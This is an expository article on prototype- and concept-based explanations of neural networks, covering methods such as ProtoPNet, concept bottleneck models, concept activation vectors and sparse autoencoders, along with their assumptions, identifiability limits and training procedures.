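# Prototype-based and concept-based explanations of neural networks

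## Local explanations, global explanations and what prototypes and concepts add

Prototype-based and concept-based explanations describe what a neural network does in terms of patterns that recur across many inputs. A prototype is an example, or part of one, that represents a pattern in the training data, such as a particular handwritten 6 or the wing of a particular sparrow. A concept is a property that many inputs share, such as "striped" or "red". Both kinds of explanation belong to explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make the decisions of machine-learning models understandable to people. Researchers developed most of these methods on image classifiers, where it is also easiest to see how the methods work.

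An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as 200 species of birds. It receives the photograph as a grid of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. During training, an automatic procedure goes through many labelled photographs and adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, until the scores are mostly right, so nobody has to write rules for turning pixel values into species.

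Most of the network is its backbone, the part that turns pixels into latent vectors. A latent vector is a list of internal numbers, also called activations, and the space of all such lists is latent space. In many image networks, the backbone produces a coarse grid with one latent vector per cell, each describing a region of the photograph. Each position in the vector is a channel, which responds to some pattern or mixture of patterns. A short final stage turns the latent vectors into class scores. A person can look at the photograph and read the scores, but the latent vectors are hard to interpret because there may be hundreds of numbers per region and none of them has a label.

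### What a heat map leaves out

A popular response to this problem is the attribution map, which scores every pixel by its contribution to the output and displays the scores as a heat map. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) presents one for a photograph that a network had classified as a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The map highlights the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe. It shows where the important pixels are, but not whether the stripe's colour or shape mattered, or how much the head counted compared with the feathers. Maps for other birds were little more informative, since they almost always highlighted the head or upper body, whatever the species.

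The researchers then split the attribution by channel and collected example images for each relevant channel. The most relevant feature for this prediction turned out to be a dotted texture, which they located on the bird's torso. A reader of the heat map alone would probably have told a story about the head. (The name "dots" is the researchers' own reading of the example images, and they acknowledge that such names are subjective.)

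Averaging the heat maps of a thousand flickers would not fix this, because the same pixel may cover an eye in one photograph, a branch in the next and sky in a third. The average would mostly show where photographers tend to place birds in the frame. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Best of both worlds* that a pixel's importance is specific to one image. One can instead average the contribution of something that stays the same from photograph to photograph, such as dotted texture. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the question people want answered as whether the "glass" or the "paper" concept mattered, and which mattered more.

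### Local, global, built in, added afterwards

A local explanation describes why a model gave a particular output for one input. A global explanation describes how the model treats a whole class or all its inputs. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reserve "global" for the logic of the whole model, whereas Schrouff and colleagues also apply it to a class of predictions, such as why, in general, a set of patients receives a certain diagnosis. The wider sense is more useful here because many prototype and concept methods work class by class.

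Global methods also have a gap. Collecting the images that most strongly activate a channel shows which patterns the network can detect, but not which ones it used for the flicker.

Prototypes and concepts are candidates for filling both gaps. A prototype is a stored latent vector that the network compares with new inputs, and it is usually tied to a training example or part of one. In few-shot learning, where a model must learn a class from a handful of examples, "prototype" often means the average of several latent vectors, which need not resemble any real example. A concept is a property that many inputs share, and the model represents it as a score, a direction or a region of latent space. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) gives trunk, branch and leaf as concepts for trees. Prototypes and concepts are closely related, because the easiest way to convey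 an unlabelled concept is to show examples of it, and anyone who sees a prototype has to work out which property of the example matters.

Some models are designed to compute their output from prototypes or concepts. Post-hoc methods look for them in a network that is already trained. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced one such method, testing with concept activation vectors, in which the user supplies example images of a concept after training.

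Researchers disagree about whether to build explanations into a network or produce them after training. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that explaining an opaque model can make matters worse, because the explanation may be false and still lend the model authority. They also deny that there is evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Achtibat and colleagues object that built-in explanations need special architectures, data, labels or training, and cannot explain the ordinary networks already in wide use. Their objection is about whether an explanation is available, so it does not directly answer the concern about whether it is true. Anyone who must explain a network already in service has only post-hoc methods to choose from, which makes the warning about false explanations more important.

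### From similar cases to learned prototypes

Explaining by example is older than modern neural networks. In artificial intelligence, case-based reasoning solves a new problem by retrieving similar problems with known solutions. The simplest similar statistical method is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new item the majority label of the most similar training items. It has to make many comparisons, and the nearest items may be poor representatives of their class. Prototype methods instead choose a small set of representative cases.

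Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015), in *The Bayesian Case Model*, combined this idea with clustering. Their model divides a dataset into clusters and describes each with a prototype, which is a real observation, and the few features that define the cluster. From a set of recipes, it learned a chili cluster with "Generic Chili Recipe" as the prototype and beer, chili powder and tomato as the defining ingredients. In an experiment, 24 people assigned recipes to clusters from lists of ingredients. They were right 85.9% of the time when each cluster was represented by its prototype's ingredients, compared with 71.3% when it was represented by the top ingredients from a standard topic model. They did not see the defining features, so the improvement came from the prototypes, but they expressed no significant preference for the prototype method.

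A typical case can also hide variety. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, therefore added "criticisms", examples that the prototypes represent badly. For one pair of dog breeds, these included dogs in costumes. According to Jitkrittum's (2017) reading-group slides on the paper, which have the same title, the pilot study had four participants. They averaged 87.5% correct with prototypes and criticisms and 75% with prototypes alone, with standard deviations of 20 and 41 points, and they were faster without the criticisms. Four people are too few to settle a difference of that size, but it remains true that a set of typical examples does not show what it fails to cover.

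Both of these methods summarise data. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built prototypes into a neural network that uses them to classify. In their network for handwritten digits, an encoder $f$, which serves as the backbone, compresses an image $x$ of 784 pixels into a latent vector of 40 numbers. The network stores 15 prototypes $p_1,\dots,p_{15}$ in the same space and computes the squared distance from the input to each. It then forms a weighted sum of the distances for each digit and converts the sums into probabilities. The weight between a prototype and the digit it resembles is usually strongly negative, so a large distance from the prototypical 6s makes the answer "6" less probable.

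Training has to keep the prototypes presentable as well as useful. Besides classification error, it penalises two averages, over the $m$ prototypes and the $n$ training images:

$$R_1=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\min_i\lVert p_j-f(x_i)\rVert^2,\qquad R_2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\min_j\lVert f(x_i)-p_j\rVert^2.$$

The term $R_1$ pulls every prototype towards some training image, while $R_2$ makes sure that every training image has a prototype nearby. On a second dataset, of cars seen from different angles, the prototypes no longer looked like real cars when the researchers removed $R_1$, and some were nearly alike when they removed $R_2$.

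A prototype in this network is still a list of 40 numbers, not an image a person can look at. Li and colleagues therefore trained a decoder alongside the classifier to turn latent vectors back into images, adding a fourth penalty for poor reconstructions. People see only the decoder's output, so the explanation can be no better than the decoder. The network was almost as accurate as an ordinary network of a similar kind, scoring 99.22% against 99.23% on digits and 93.5% against 94.2% on cars, where the difference was one image in a test set of 154. But these images are small and tidy, so the results are weak evidence about photographs of birds.

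Comparing whole images was also a problem. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a strawberry cheesecake, whose topping resembles part of a pancake recipe while the rest resembles a plain cheesecake, so no single recipe is the right comparison. ProtoPNet, a 2019 classifier for bird species and other fine-grained classes, compares parts of images instead. It also needs no decoder, because each prototype is tied to a patch of a real training image.

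### One unit for a decision and a class

The central claim for prototypes and concepts is that the same unit can explain a single decision and a whole class. *Opening the Black-Box* (2024), a review of explanation methods in remote sensing, states it for prototypes: looking at the prototypes gives the global explanation, and their similarity to one input gives the local one. In the simplest designs this is a matter of arithmetic. Let $s_j(x)$ be the strength with which unit $j$ is present in input $x$. The score for class $c$ is then

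$$\text{score}_c(x)=\sum_j w_{jc}\,s_j(x).$$

The products $w_{jc}s_j(x)$ for one photograph make up a local explanation, because the strengths $s_j(x)$ change with every photograph. The weights $w_{jc}$ stay the same for all photographs, so together with pictures or names of the units they make up a global explanation. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes both prototype networks and concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, as a representation intended for people to understand that feeds a classification layer.

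PIP-Net, a later classifier that works with image parts, has no negative weights, so a prototype can only add evidence for a class. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) compares it to a scoring sheet for this reason. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) points out that the prototypes with non-zero weight for a class give that class's exact score. They do not by themselves explain why the class won, because rival classes use other prototypes.

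*Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) gives a local explanation by showing the three most active prototypes for a test image, and a global one by showing the ten best-matching patches for each of eight prototypes. Those eight were chosen because they were "reasonable looking". That is acceptable for an illustration, but a full account of the model would have to include the prototypes that don't look reasonable.

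Schrouff and colleagues note that using one method for both local and global explanations lets one compare a single case directly with the average of its class. The comparison is useful only if unit $j$ represents the same thing in both explanations and represents what people take it to represent, and the formula guarantees neither condition.

### Stable in what sense, meaningful in what sense

It is natural to want units that are "stable and meaningful", but each word raises several questions, and there is no agreed test for either. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of part-prototype models, lists the quality of prototypes and the lack of standardised evaluation among the field's open problems.

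Stability can refer to at least four things.

- Small changes to the input. If someone brightens the flicker photograph slightly, the same units should respond in the same places.
- Retraining. Li and colleagues placed their 15 prototypes at random before training, and nothing in the cost function forces a second run to end with the same 15.
- Probe datasets. A probe dataset is the set of labelled examples with which a user defines a concept for a trained network. Two collections of striped pictures may define two different directions in latent space.
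- Layers. A network computes in successive layers, each with its own latent space, and a concept may appear to matter in one layer and not in another.

An explanation can be unstable and still accurate. Two training runs produce two models that may decide differently, and if they do, accurate explanations of them should differ too. A prototype match that moves when the photograph gets slightly brighter may also reflect the computation accurately, but it is of little use to someone who wants to know what the network has learned about flickers.

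A unit can be "meaningful" in three senses, the first being that people recognise it. Often they don't, and *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users of PIP-Net frequently meet prototypical parts with no clear meaning. People can also recognise a unit but misunderstand what the model is using. Poché and colleagues describe two objects that are both red and round, where a person assumes that colour is the common feature but the model relies on shape.

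A unit may instead be meaningful because it matches an annotation, for example by responding where annotators have marked "wing". This is easier to measure, but only for parts and properties that someone has annotated.

Finally, a unit may be meaningful because it affects the model's output. Its appearance can be a poor guide to this effect. One of the digit prototypes looks like a 2, but distance from it counts more heavily against the classes "7" and "8" (weights of −4.82 and −4.14) than against "2" (−2.69).

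A network's activations can encode a concept that people recognise even when the network doesn't need that concept for its task. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, and colour had nothing to do with the answer. The network classified every test image correctly, but its activations also contained a direction that separated red from green, matching the colour labels. When the researchers applied the standard concept test, colour appeared to have a significant influence in two of the three layers. Its apparent effect was positive in the first two layers and negative in the third.

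## Choosing the unit of explanation and knowing what it assumes

To explain a classifier with prototypes or concepts, one first has to choose the recurring unit. The five common choices need different labels and different access to the model, and each makes sense only if latent space is organised in a way that suits it.

The unit can be a stored part of a training image, which a part-prototype model compares with regions of a new image. This requires no labels beyond class labels, but it usually requires training the classifier specifically to use prototypes. It assumes that if one patch is closer to a prototype in latent space than another patch is, a person will also find it more similar to the prototype, and in the respect that the explanation suggests.

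Using human-labelled concepts requires annotators to record which concepts from a fixed list appear in each training image. A concept bottleneck model can then learn to predict these concepts, which already have names. The user has to assume that the list covers what the task requires and that a score for "hooked bill" depends on the bill in the image.

A user can also define a concept with examples, such as pictures with and without stripes. This works on a trained network if its activations are accessible. Methods such as concept activation vectors find a direction in the activations that separates the two sets of pictures. They assume that such a direction exists and that the sets differ in little besides stripes. If all the striped pictures show zebras, the direction may represent zebras.

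A language model can do much of the annotators' work by listing visible features that distinguish a sparrow from a finch. A second model, which places images and phrases in a shared latent space, then scores each image against each phrase. This method assumes that the listed features are visible in these particular images and that the closeness between an image and a phrase measures the presence of the feature.

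Finally, researchers can search the activations for concepts without any labels. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) divides this into two steps. The first is to learn a concept dictionary, a set of vectors whose weighted sums approximate the activations, and the second is to estimate how important each entry is. People try to name the entries afterwards. The method requires activations from many inputs and assumes the activations are structured the way the dictionary's form prescribes.

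### When a direction works and when it fails

The usual assumption about form is that a concept is one direction in latent space. The strong version, which applies to all of a model's concepts at once, is the linear representation hypothesis. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, define it through a dictionary of $c$ directions $d_1,\dots,d_c$. Every activation vector $x$ of $d$ numbers must be a sum

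$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{c} z_i\,d_i$$

in which only a few of the strengths $z_i$ differ from zero. There must be far more directions than numbers in the vector ($c\gg d$), and any two directions must be nearly at right angles. Their dictionary for DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, had 32,000 directions for vectors of 768 numbers, with eight active per image patch. It accounted for more than 88% of the variance in the activations.

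A two-dimensional latent space with coordinates $(a,b)$ can show when a direction works. Suppose that plain patches have $a$ near 0, striped patches have $a$ near 3, and $b$ records brightness. The direction $v=(1,0)$ gives each patch the score $a$, which is higher for striped patches and does not depend on brightness. A threshold of 1.5 separates the two groups.

Now suppose that the two numbers encode hue. Hue is circular, because red leads through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red. A natural code puts the hue with angle $\theta$ at $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, with red at 0°, yellow at 60°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. The direction $(1,0)$ gives green and blue the same score, −0.5. Every other direction also gives some pairs of different hues the same score, because a direction at angle $\varphi$ gives the score $\cos(\theta-\varphi)$, which is equal for hues equally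 far to either side of $\varphi$. No direction can separate all coloured patches from grey ones if grey lies at the centre of the ring, because any straight line with the centre on one side has less than half of the ring on the other.

A direction can still detect a narrow range of hues. The condition $\cos\theta>0.9$ holds within about 26° of red. A test for "red" may therefore succeed even though hue as a whole has no direction in the latent space, and a user who tests only for red would not discover this. Changing activations along the direction is riskier. Adding $(1,0)$ to green, at $(-0.5,\,0.87)$, gives $(0.5,\,0.87)$, which is yellow. A user might expect adding it again to give red, but the result is $(1.5,\,0.87)$, which lies off the ring and corresponds to no hue.

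The assumption is more plausible for concepts with two values. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) treats gender in language models as such a concept. "Man" and "woman" differ mainly in gender, as do "king" and "queen". According to the paper, the representation of a binary concept like this reduces to one direction under the conditions of its theory.

But rings do occur in trained networks. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B texts that varied mainly in one value, such as the day of the week. The activations for the days formed a cycle, and those for colours lay on a curved surface, called a manifold, with hue running around it. Moving activations gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" examples smoothly changed the probabilities of the model's next words,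 so the shape affects the output.

This matters for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn a large dictionary of concepts, only a few of which are active for any input. An SAE can represent a ring with a few entries that together give the position on it, or with many entries that each cover a short arc. Bhalla and colleagues found that trained SAEs mix these solutions. They suggest that this may be why dictionaries differ between training runs, since two runs can divide the same ring into different arcs and reconstruct it equally well. If so, the instability is less worrying as evidence about the network, but it still makes it harder to report what an individual entry means.

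### Regions and blocks of directions

One alternative is to treat a concept as a region. In the simplest case the region is a cluster, and an input has the concept if its latent vector lies near the cluster's centre. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that concepts are convex regions, which means that any point on a straight line between two members is also a member. This condition excludes the hue ring, because the midpoint between red and cyan is grey, which lies inside the ring rather than on it. The full disc of colours, which includes grey, is convex.

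Fel and colleagues build on this idea in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. They propose that the representation of an image patch is a sum of several mixtures, each drawn from its own group of landmark points, or archetypes. A patch of a rabbit might combine a mixture of animals, a mixture of colours and a mixture of textures. If $S$ is the set of active groups and $T_g$ contains the archetypes $a_j$ of group $g$, then

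$$x=\sum_{g\in S}\;\sum_{j\in T_g} w_{gj}\,a_j,\qquad w_{gj}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j\in T_g}w_{gj}=1.$$

The weights in a group sum to one, so every mixture stays within the region its archetypes span. There is therefore a maximum amount of "rabbit" that a mixture can contain, whereas a direction can be followed indefinitely.

The network's architecture partly supports this picture. DINOv2 is a transformer, so each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the heads' outputs are added together. This makes sums of mixtures natural, but it does not show that any mixture corresponds to something people would name. The researchers also found that about ten archetypes per image could reconstruct its patches at least as well as their SAE did. These archetypes compress each image well, but because they are found separately for each image, they do not yet provide a vocabulary for a whole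 class. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and note that other geometries could produce the same patterns.

Another alternative keeps directions but groups them. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, introduce block-sparse featurizers, which approximate an activation by a few active blocks:

$$x\approx\sum_{g\in S} z_g D_g.$$

Each block $D_g$ contains $b$ directions, and $z_g$ gives the coordinates along them. The length $\lVert z_g\rVert$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and the position within the block shows which variety it is. A single block with $b=2$ would solve both problems in the hue example, since every hue would have length 1, grey would have length 0, and the coordinates would identify the hue. The individual axes of a block are arbitrary because rotating them changes nothing, so naming them one by one isn't useful.

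The researchers tested the method on InceptionV1, an older image classifier with well-known neurons that respond to curves. As they turned synthetic curves through 360°, each neuron or SAE entry responded only to a narrow range of orientations, whereas one block stayed active throughout. In the newer image network DINOv3, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when allowed 16. The researchers also rendered twelve three-dimensional objects under a moving sun and found a block whose strength followed the amount of light on the object. Some match was likely because they had searched for blocks that varied with the lighting, but this block followed the light on all twelve objects.

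On synthetic sums of known shapes, the blocks recovered 93–97% of each shape's variance, while an ordinary SAE recovered about 53%. This test favors the blocks, because the researchers generated the data under the same assumption that the blocks make. They also suspect that the method would work poorly on language and video. Someone who has found a ring in an image network has good reason to try blocks, but there is less reason to make them the default everywhere.

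### Missing concepts and concepts that move together

An explanation in terms of a fixed list of concepts also assumes that the list is complete enough for the task. Strictly, a list is complete if the input $x$ doesn't further help predict the class $y$ once the concept values $c$ are known, so that $p(y\mid c,x)=p(y\mid c)$. Few lists will meet this standard, so in practice the user has to judge how much the missing information matters for predicting $y$.

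Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, calculate the cost for a simple model in which all concepts follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Suppose that the label is positive when $c+u$ plus some noise exceeds zero, where $c$ is on the list and $u$ is missing. Let $c$ have variance 1 and covariance $r$ with $u$, and let the noise and the part of $u$ that $c$ cannot predict have a combined variance of 1. Their formula for the best possible accuracy from $c$ alone then becomes

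$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\lvert 1+r\rvert .$$

With $r=0$ this is 75%. It rises to 81% with $r=0.5$, because the listed concept partly substitutes for the missing one, and falls to 65% with $r=-0.5$, because the two tend to offset each other. Accuracy alone therefore does not show how much is missing. A concept score can also carry information about an absent concept, a problem known as leakage.

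Users who change one concept score and leave the rest alone also assume that each concept can change without the others changing. This assumption is weaker than statistical independence. White upperparts and a gull-like shape may often occur together in a collection of photographs, but a dark-backed bird with the same shape is still possible. By contrast, a person on the Earth's surface cannot move closer to the North Pole without moving away from the South Pole, so it makes no sense to change only one of those distances.

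The two poles are the motivating example for what Parisini and colleagues call concept frustration. A traveller who knows only the two distances expects them always to oppose each other. But someone who descends below the surface gets closer to both poles, and the missing concept, depth, makes the known ones look contradictory. Let $s(r,l)$ be the similarity of two listed concepts inside the model, and let $j$ be a direction found without labels. The three are frustrated if

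$$\operatorname{sign}s(r,l)\neq\operatorname{sign}\bigl(s(r,j)\,s(l,j)\bigr).$$

For the poles, the left side is negative and the right side positive, because depth opposes both distances. The similarity measure gives more weight to directions that affect a separate classifier's output near its decision boundary. In simulations, this weighted measure distinguished a round Earth from a flat one, but an unweighted one did not.

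They then trained concept bottleneck models to tell gulls from terns using white upperparts and gull-like shape. Adding solid wing pattern as a third concept reduced the frustration between the other two ($p=0.0488$). This evidence is weak because it comes from ten cross-validation runs with overlapping training data. The researchers had also chosen the wing pattern because it formed a frustrated triple, so they already knew the concept was missing. It remains unclear whether the measure can help a user find a missing concept they don't already know about.

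### Why data alone do not fix the units

A learning algorithm cannot, in general, find the right concepts from data alone, however much data is collected. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves this for disentangling, which means recovering the separate factors that produced the data, such as size and brightness. The result applies when there are at least two independent, continuous factors, the learner sees only the resulting inputs, and nothing restricts the models or how the factors produce the data.

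The reason is easy to see with two factors. Let $z_1$ be a bird's size and $z_2$ its brightness, and suppose that they are independent and follow the same Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Define

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

These are also independent Gaussian factors, roughly "large and bright" and "large and dark". Any process that makes pictures from $z_1$ and $z_2$ can be rewritten to start from $u_1$ and $u_2$ and produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. We therefore cannot tell from unlabelled photographs which pair was used, however many photographs we have. The same problem arises with other continuous distributions, because we can rescale each factor until it is Gaussian, rotate the pair as above, and then undo the rescaling.

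Locatello and colleagues also compared methods in practice and found that well-disentangled models apparently could not be identified without supervision. The later *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the evaluation metrics are not always consistent about what counts as disentangled, so the best score does not establish that a model is disentangled.

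The ambiguity remains even when there is a trained network to explain. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel et al.) proves that, if activations are sums of mixtures, one layer's activations generally do not determine the groups of archetypes. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles pointing in opposite directions, but also the sum of three line segments, so the same set of activations could come from two concepts with three archetypes each or from three concepts with two each. The paper suggests using attention weights and earlier layers to decide between such groupings, since these record how the network formed the sum.

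Concepts are identifiable when the available information determines them up to harmless changes, such as their order. This requires an added assumption or some supervision. If the concepts combine linearly and at most one is Gaussian, classical independent component analysis recovers them up to order and scale. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) instead relies on class labels, and shows that sufficiently diverse classes can identify hidden concepts without a specific parametric model. For instance, comparing two species that differ in size but not in brightness helps to single out size. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) uses observed attributes that shift the distribution of the hidden concepts.

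A small amount of supervision may be enough to match the concepts of different models. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) found that, on real data, objectives without paired examples failed to match concepts input by input, but pairing as little as 1% of the data restored the match. Two matching dictionaries can still both contain concepts that nobody recognises, so pairing addresses consistency more than meaning.

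Concept labels also have limits. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions for identifying both the concepts and the rule that turns them into a class. Existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, and a model can reach high accuracy with poor concepts even when it is given the correct rule. Labels also constrain only a concept's score, not the internal features behind it, as Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) note in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*. On bird photographs, a model that represents each concept by several numbers predicted concepts slightly better than a standard bottleneck (91.5% against 90.8%), but scored lower on their measure of whether each concept has its own coherent group of features (0.36 against 0.50). These figures come from single training runs.

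### Matching a method to the situation

In practice, the choice depends mostly on whether the user can train a new classifier, what labels exist, and whether the user already has a question about a particular concept.

| Situation | Family to try first | Assumption to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The user can train a classifier, has only class labels, and works in a field where experts compare cases | Part-prototype model | Patches that are close in latent space look alike to people in the relevant respect |
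| The user can train a classifier, has concept labels, and wants to correct wrong concepts | Concept bottleneck model | The list is complete enough, and one concept can change while the others stay fixed |
| The user can train a classifier and can describe the relevant features in words, but has no concept labels | Concept bottleneck model with concepts named by a language model | The named features are visible, and the image–text scores track them |
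| The network is fixed, its activations are accessible, and the user asks about a particular concept | Concept activation vector from example sets | The concept has a direction, and the sets differ in little else |
| The network is fixed, its activations are accessible, and the user does not know which concepts matter | Concept dictionary from matrix factorisation or an SAE | Concepts combine as the dictionary prescribes, and similar entries return after retraining |
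| The property is circular or varies in several ways, as hue, orientation and lighting do | Block-sparse featurizer, so far mainly for image models | A small block of directions contains the whole property |
| The user sees only the network's outputs | None of these directly; a new interpretable model would explain its own decisions | The new model decides as the original does, and for the same reasons |

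## Building a classifier that compares image parts with prototypes

Someone who can train a new classifier but has only class labels will usually start from ProtoPNet (prototypical part network). In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) designed it to imitate how a birdwatcher justifies an identification by comparing the bird's head or wing with those of known species. Most later part-prototype models change only one or two of its steps, so it helps to first see how the original processes a photograph.

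### From a photograph to a class score

The backbone turns a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of latent vectors. Each vector has 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the settings. It corresponds roughly to a 32-by-32-pixel square of the photograph, although the surrounding pixels also influence it. Chen and colleagues started with standard backbones already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of objects and animals, and trained them further on photographs of birds.

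A prototype $p_j$ is a vector of the same length as one of these 49 latent vectors. Each class has ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 for 200 bird species. At every grid position, the network computes the squared distance $d^2$ between the latent vector $z$ and each prototype, and turns it into a similarity:

$$d^2=\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2,\qquad s_j(z)=\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the similarity finite when the match is exact. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, a squared distance of 0.02 gives a similarity of about 3.9, and one of 0.3 gives about 1.5. The similarity is 9.2 for an exact match and approaches zero as the distance grows. The values 3.9 and 1.5 are close to those in an example from the paper, in which a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's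 head.

For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities. A wing prototype can therefore match a wing anywhere in the photograph, but the number passed on does not record where the match was or whether there was more than one. The score for class $k$ is a weighted sum over all the prototypes,

$$\text{score}_k(x)=\sum_j w_{kj}\,\max_z s_j(z),$$

and a final step converts the class scores into probabilities.

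In one of the paper's example photographs, a red-bellied woodpecker's head scored 6.499 against a prototypical head of the species, and its wing scored 4.392 against a prototypical wing. If both weights were 1, their initial value in training, these two matches would add 10.9 points to the class's score. The class's other prototypes also add points, and the network classified the photograph correctly because this class had the highest total. With the same $\varepsilon$ as before, the two similarities correspond to squared distances of about 0.0014 and 0.012, so large differences in similarity can come from very small differences in latent space.

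### Training the backbone and prototypes together

The prototypes start as random vectors. In the first stage of training, the network adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together, while the last layer's weights stay at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. The quantity to minimise is

$$\frac1n\sum_i \text{CrsEnt}_i+\lambda_1\,\text{Clst}+\lambda_2\,\text{Sep},$$

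where $n$ is the number of training images and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the last two terms. The cross-entropy $\text{CrsEnt}_i$ is large when image $i$'s correct class receives a low probability. If $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes that belong to the correct class $y_i$, the other two terms are

$$\text{Clst}=\frac1n\sum_i\min_{p_j\in P_{y_i}}\min_z\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2,\qquad \text{Sep}=-\frac1n\sum_i\min_{p_j\notin P_{y_i}}\min_z\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2.$$

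The cluster term Clst resembles the term $R_2$ in the digit network of Li and colleagues. It is small when every training image has a patch near a prototype of its class. The separation term Sep is new. It has a minus sign, so the loss falls as the nearest prototype of any wrong class moves further from the image's patches.

Suppose a warbler prototype represents a patch of grass, and a sparrow photograph also contains grass. The match raises the warbler's score, lowers the sparrow's score by half as much and makes Sep worse. Training will therefore tend to move the prototype away from grass, but only if photographs of other species also contain grass. If every photograph of an albatross shows the sea and no other photograph does, a prototype of the sea satisfies all three terms. The training labels name only the species, so the network gets no signal that the sea isn't part of the bird.

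Chen and colleagues inspected the image patches closest to each prototype. A typical prototype's closest patches showed the heads of black-footed albatrosses, or the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. Prototypes whose closest patches came from several classes usually represented background, and an automatic pruning step can remove them. This step would miss a prototype that represented the sea in albatross photos, because its closest patches would all come from one class.

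### Tying each prototype to a training patch

After the first stage, a prototype is still only a vector that was useful for training. The second stage, projection, replaces it with the nearest latent vector from any training image of the same class:

$$p_j\leftarrow\arg\min_{z\in Z_j}\lVert z-p_j\rVert.$$

Here $Z_j$ contains all patch vectors from the training images of the prototype's class. The prototype now equals the latent vector of a real patch.

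Moving the prototypes could change the predictions, and the paper includes a theorem about when it does not. Let $b$ be a prototype before projection and $a$ the same prototype afterwards, and let $z$ be the patch of the input closest to $b$. The theorem applies to an image that the network already classifies correctly, under these conditions:

- The patch $z$ is still the closest one after the prototype moves.
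- Every class has the same number $m'$ of prototypes, and each prototype has weight 1 for its own class and 0 for the others.
- For some $\delta$ between 0 and 1, prototypes of the correct class satisfy $\lVert a-b\rVert\le(\sqrt{1+\delta}-1)\lVert z-b\rVert$ and $\lVert z-b\rVert\le\sqrt{1-\delta}$.
- Prototypes of all other classes satisfy $\lVert a-b\rVert\le\theta\lVert z-b\rVert-\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $\theta$ is the smaller of $\sqrt{1+\delta}-1$ and $1-1/\sqrt{2-\delta}$.

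Projection can then lower the correct class's score by at most

$$\Delta=m'\log\bigl((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\bigr)$$

and raise any other score by at most the same amount. If the correct class was at least $2\Delta$ ahead of the runner-up, the prediction stays the same.

Strict conditions limit the guarantee. With $\delta=0.5$, a prototype of the correct class may move by at most 22% of its distance from the patch it matches, so the prototypes that match best can move least. With ten prototypes per class, $\Delta$ is then 8.1 and the required lead is 16.2 points. For any $\delta$, the required lead is at least $20\log 2\approx13.9$ points, at which the network assigns the correct class about a million times the probability of the runner-up. The condition on the weights does not hold exactly, because the first stage of training uses −0.5 where the theorem requires 0.

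Predictions can survive projection even when the theorem does not apply. The practical test is to measure accuracy immediately before and after projection. A large drop would mean that the learned prototypes were far from any real patch, and that the patches in the explanation are poor substitutes for what the network had learned. The theorem covers only predictions, so it does not guarantee that people will understand the chosen patch in the way the network uses it. The next section presents evidence that they often don't.

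### Fitting the last layer and drawing the patches

In the third stage, the backbone and the prototypes stay as they are and training adjusts only the last layer's weights. It minimises the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the size of the weights between prototypes and classes they do not belong to:

$$\lambda\sum_k\sum_{p_j\notin P_k}\lvert w_{kj}\rvert.$$

The penalty pushes these weights from −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid reasoning of the form "this is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a warbler", which is harder to follow than positive evidence. ProtoPNet's original training procedure only discourages negative weights, although *This looks like what?* describes the weights as constrained to be positive. It is therefore worth checking a trained model's scoring sheet for negative weights. The three stages can be repeated in a cycle. The last-layer problem is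 convex, so training that layer can't get stuck in an inferior local solution.

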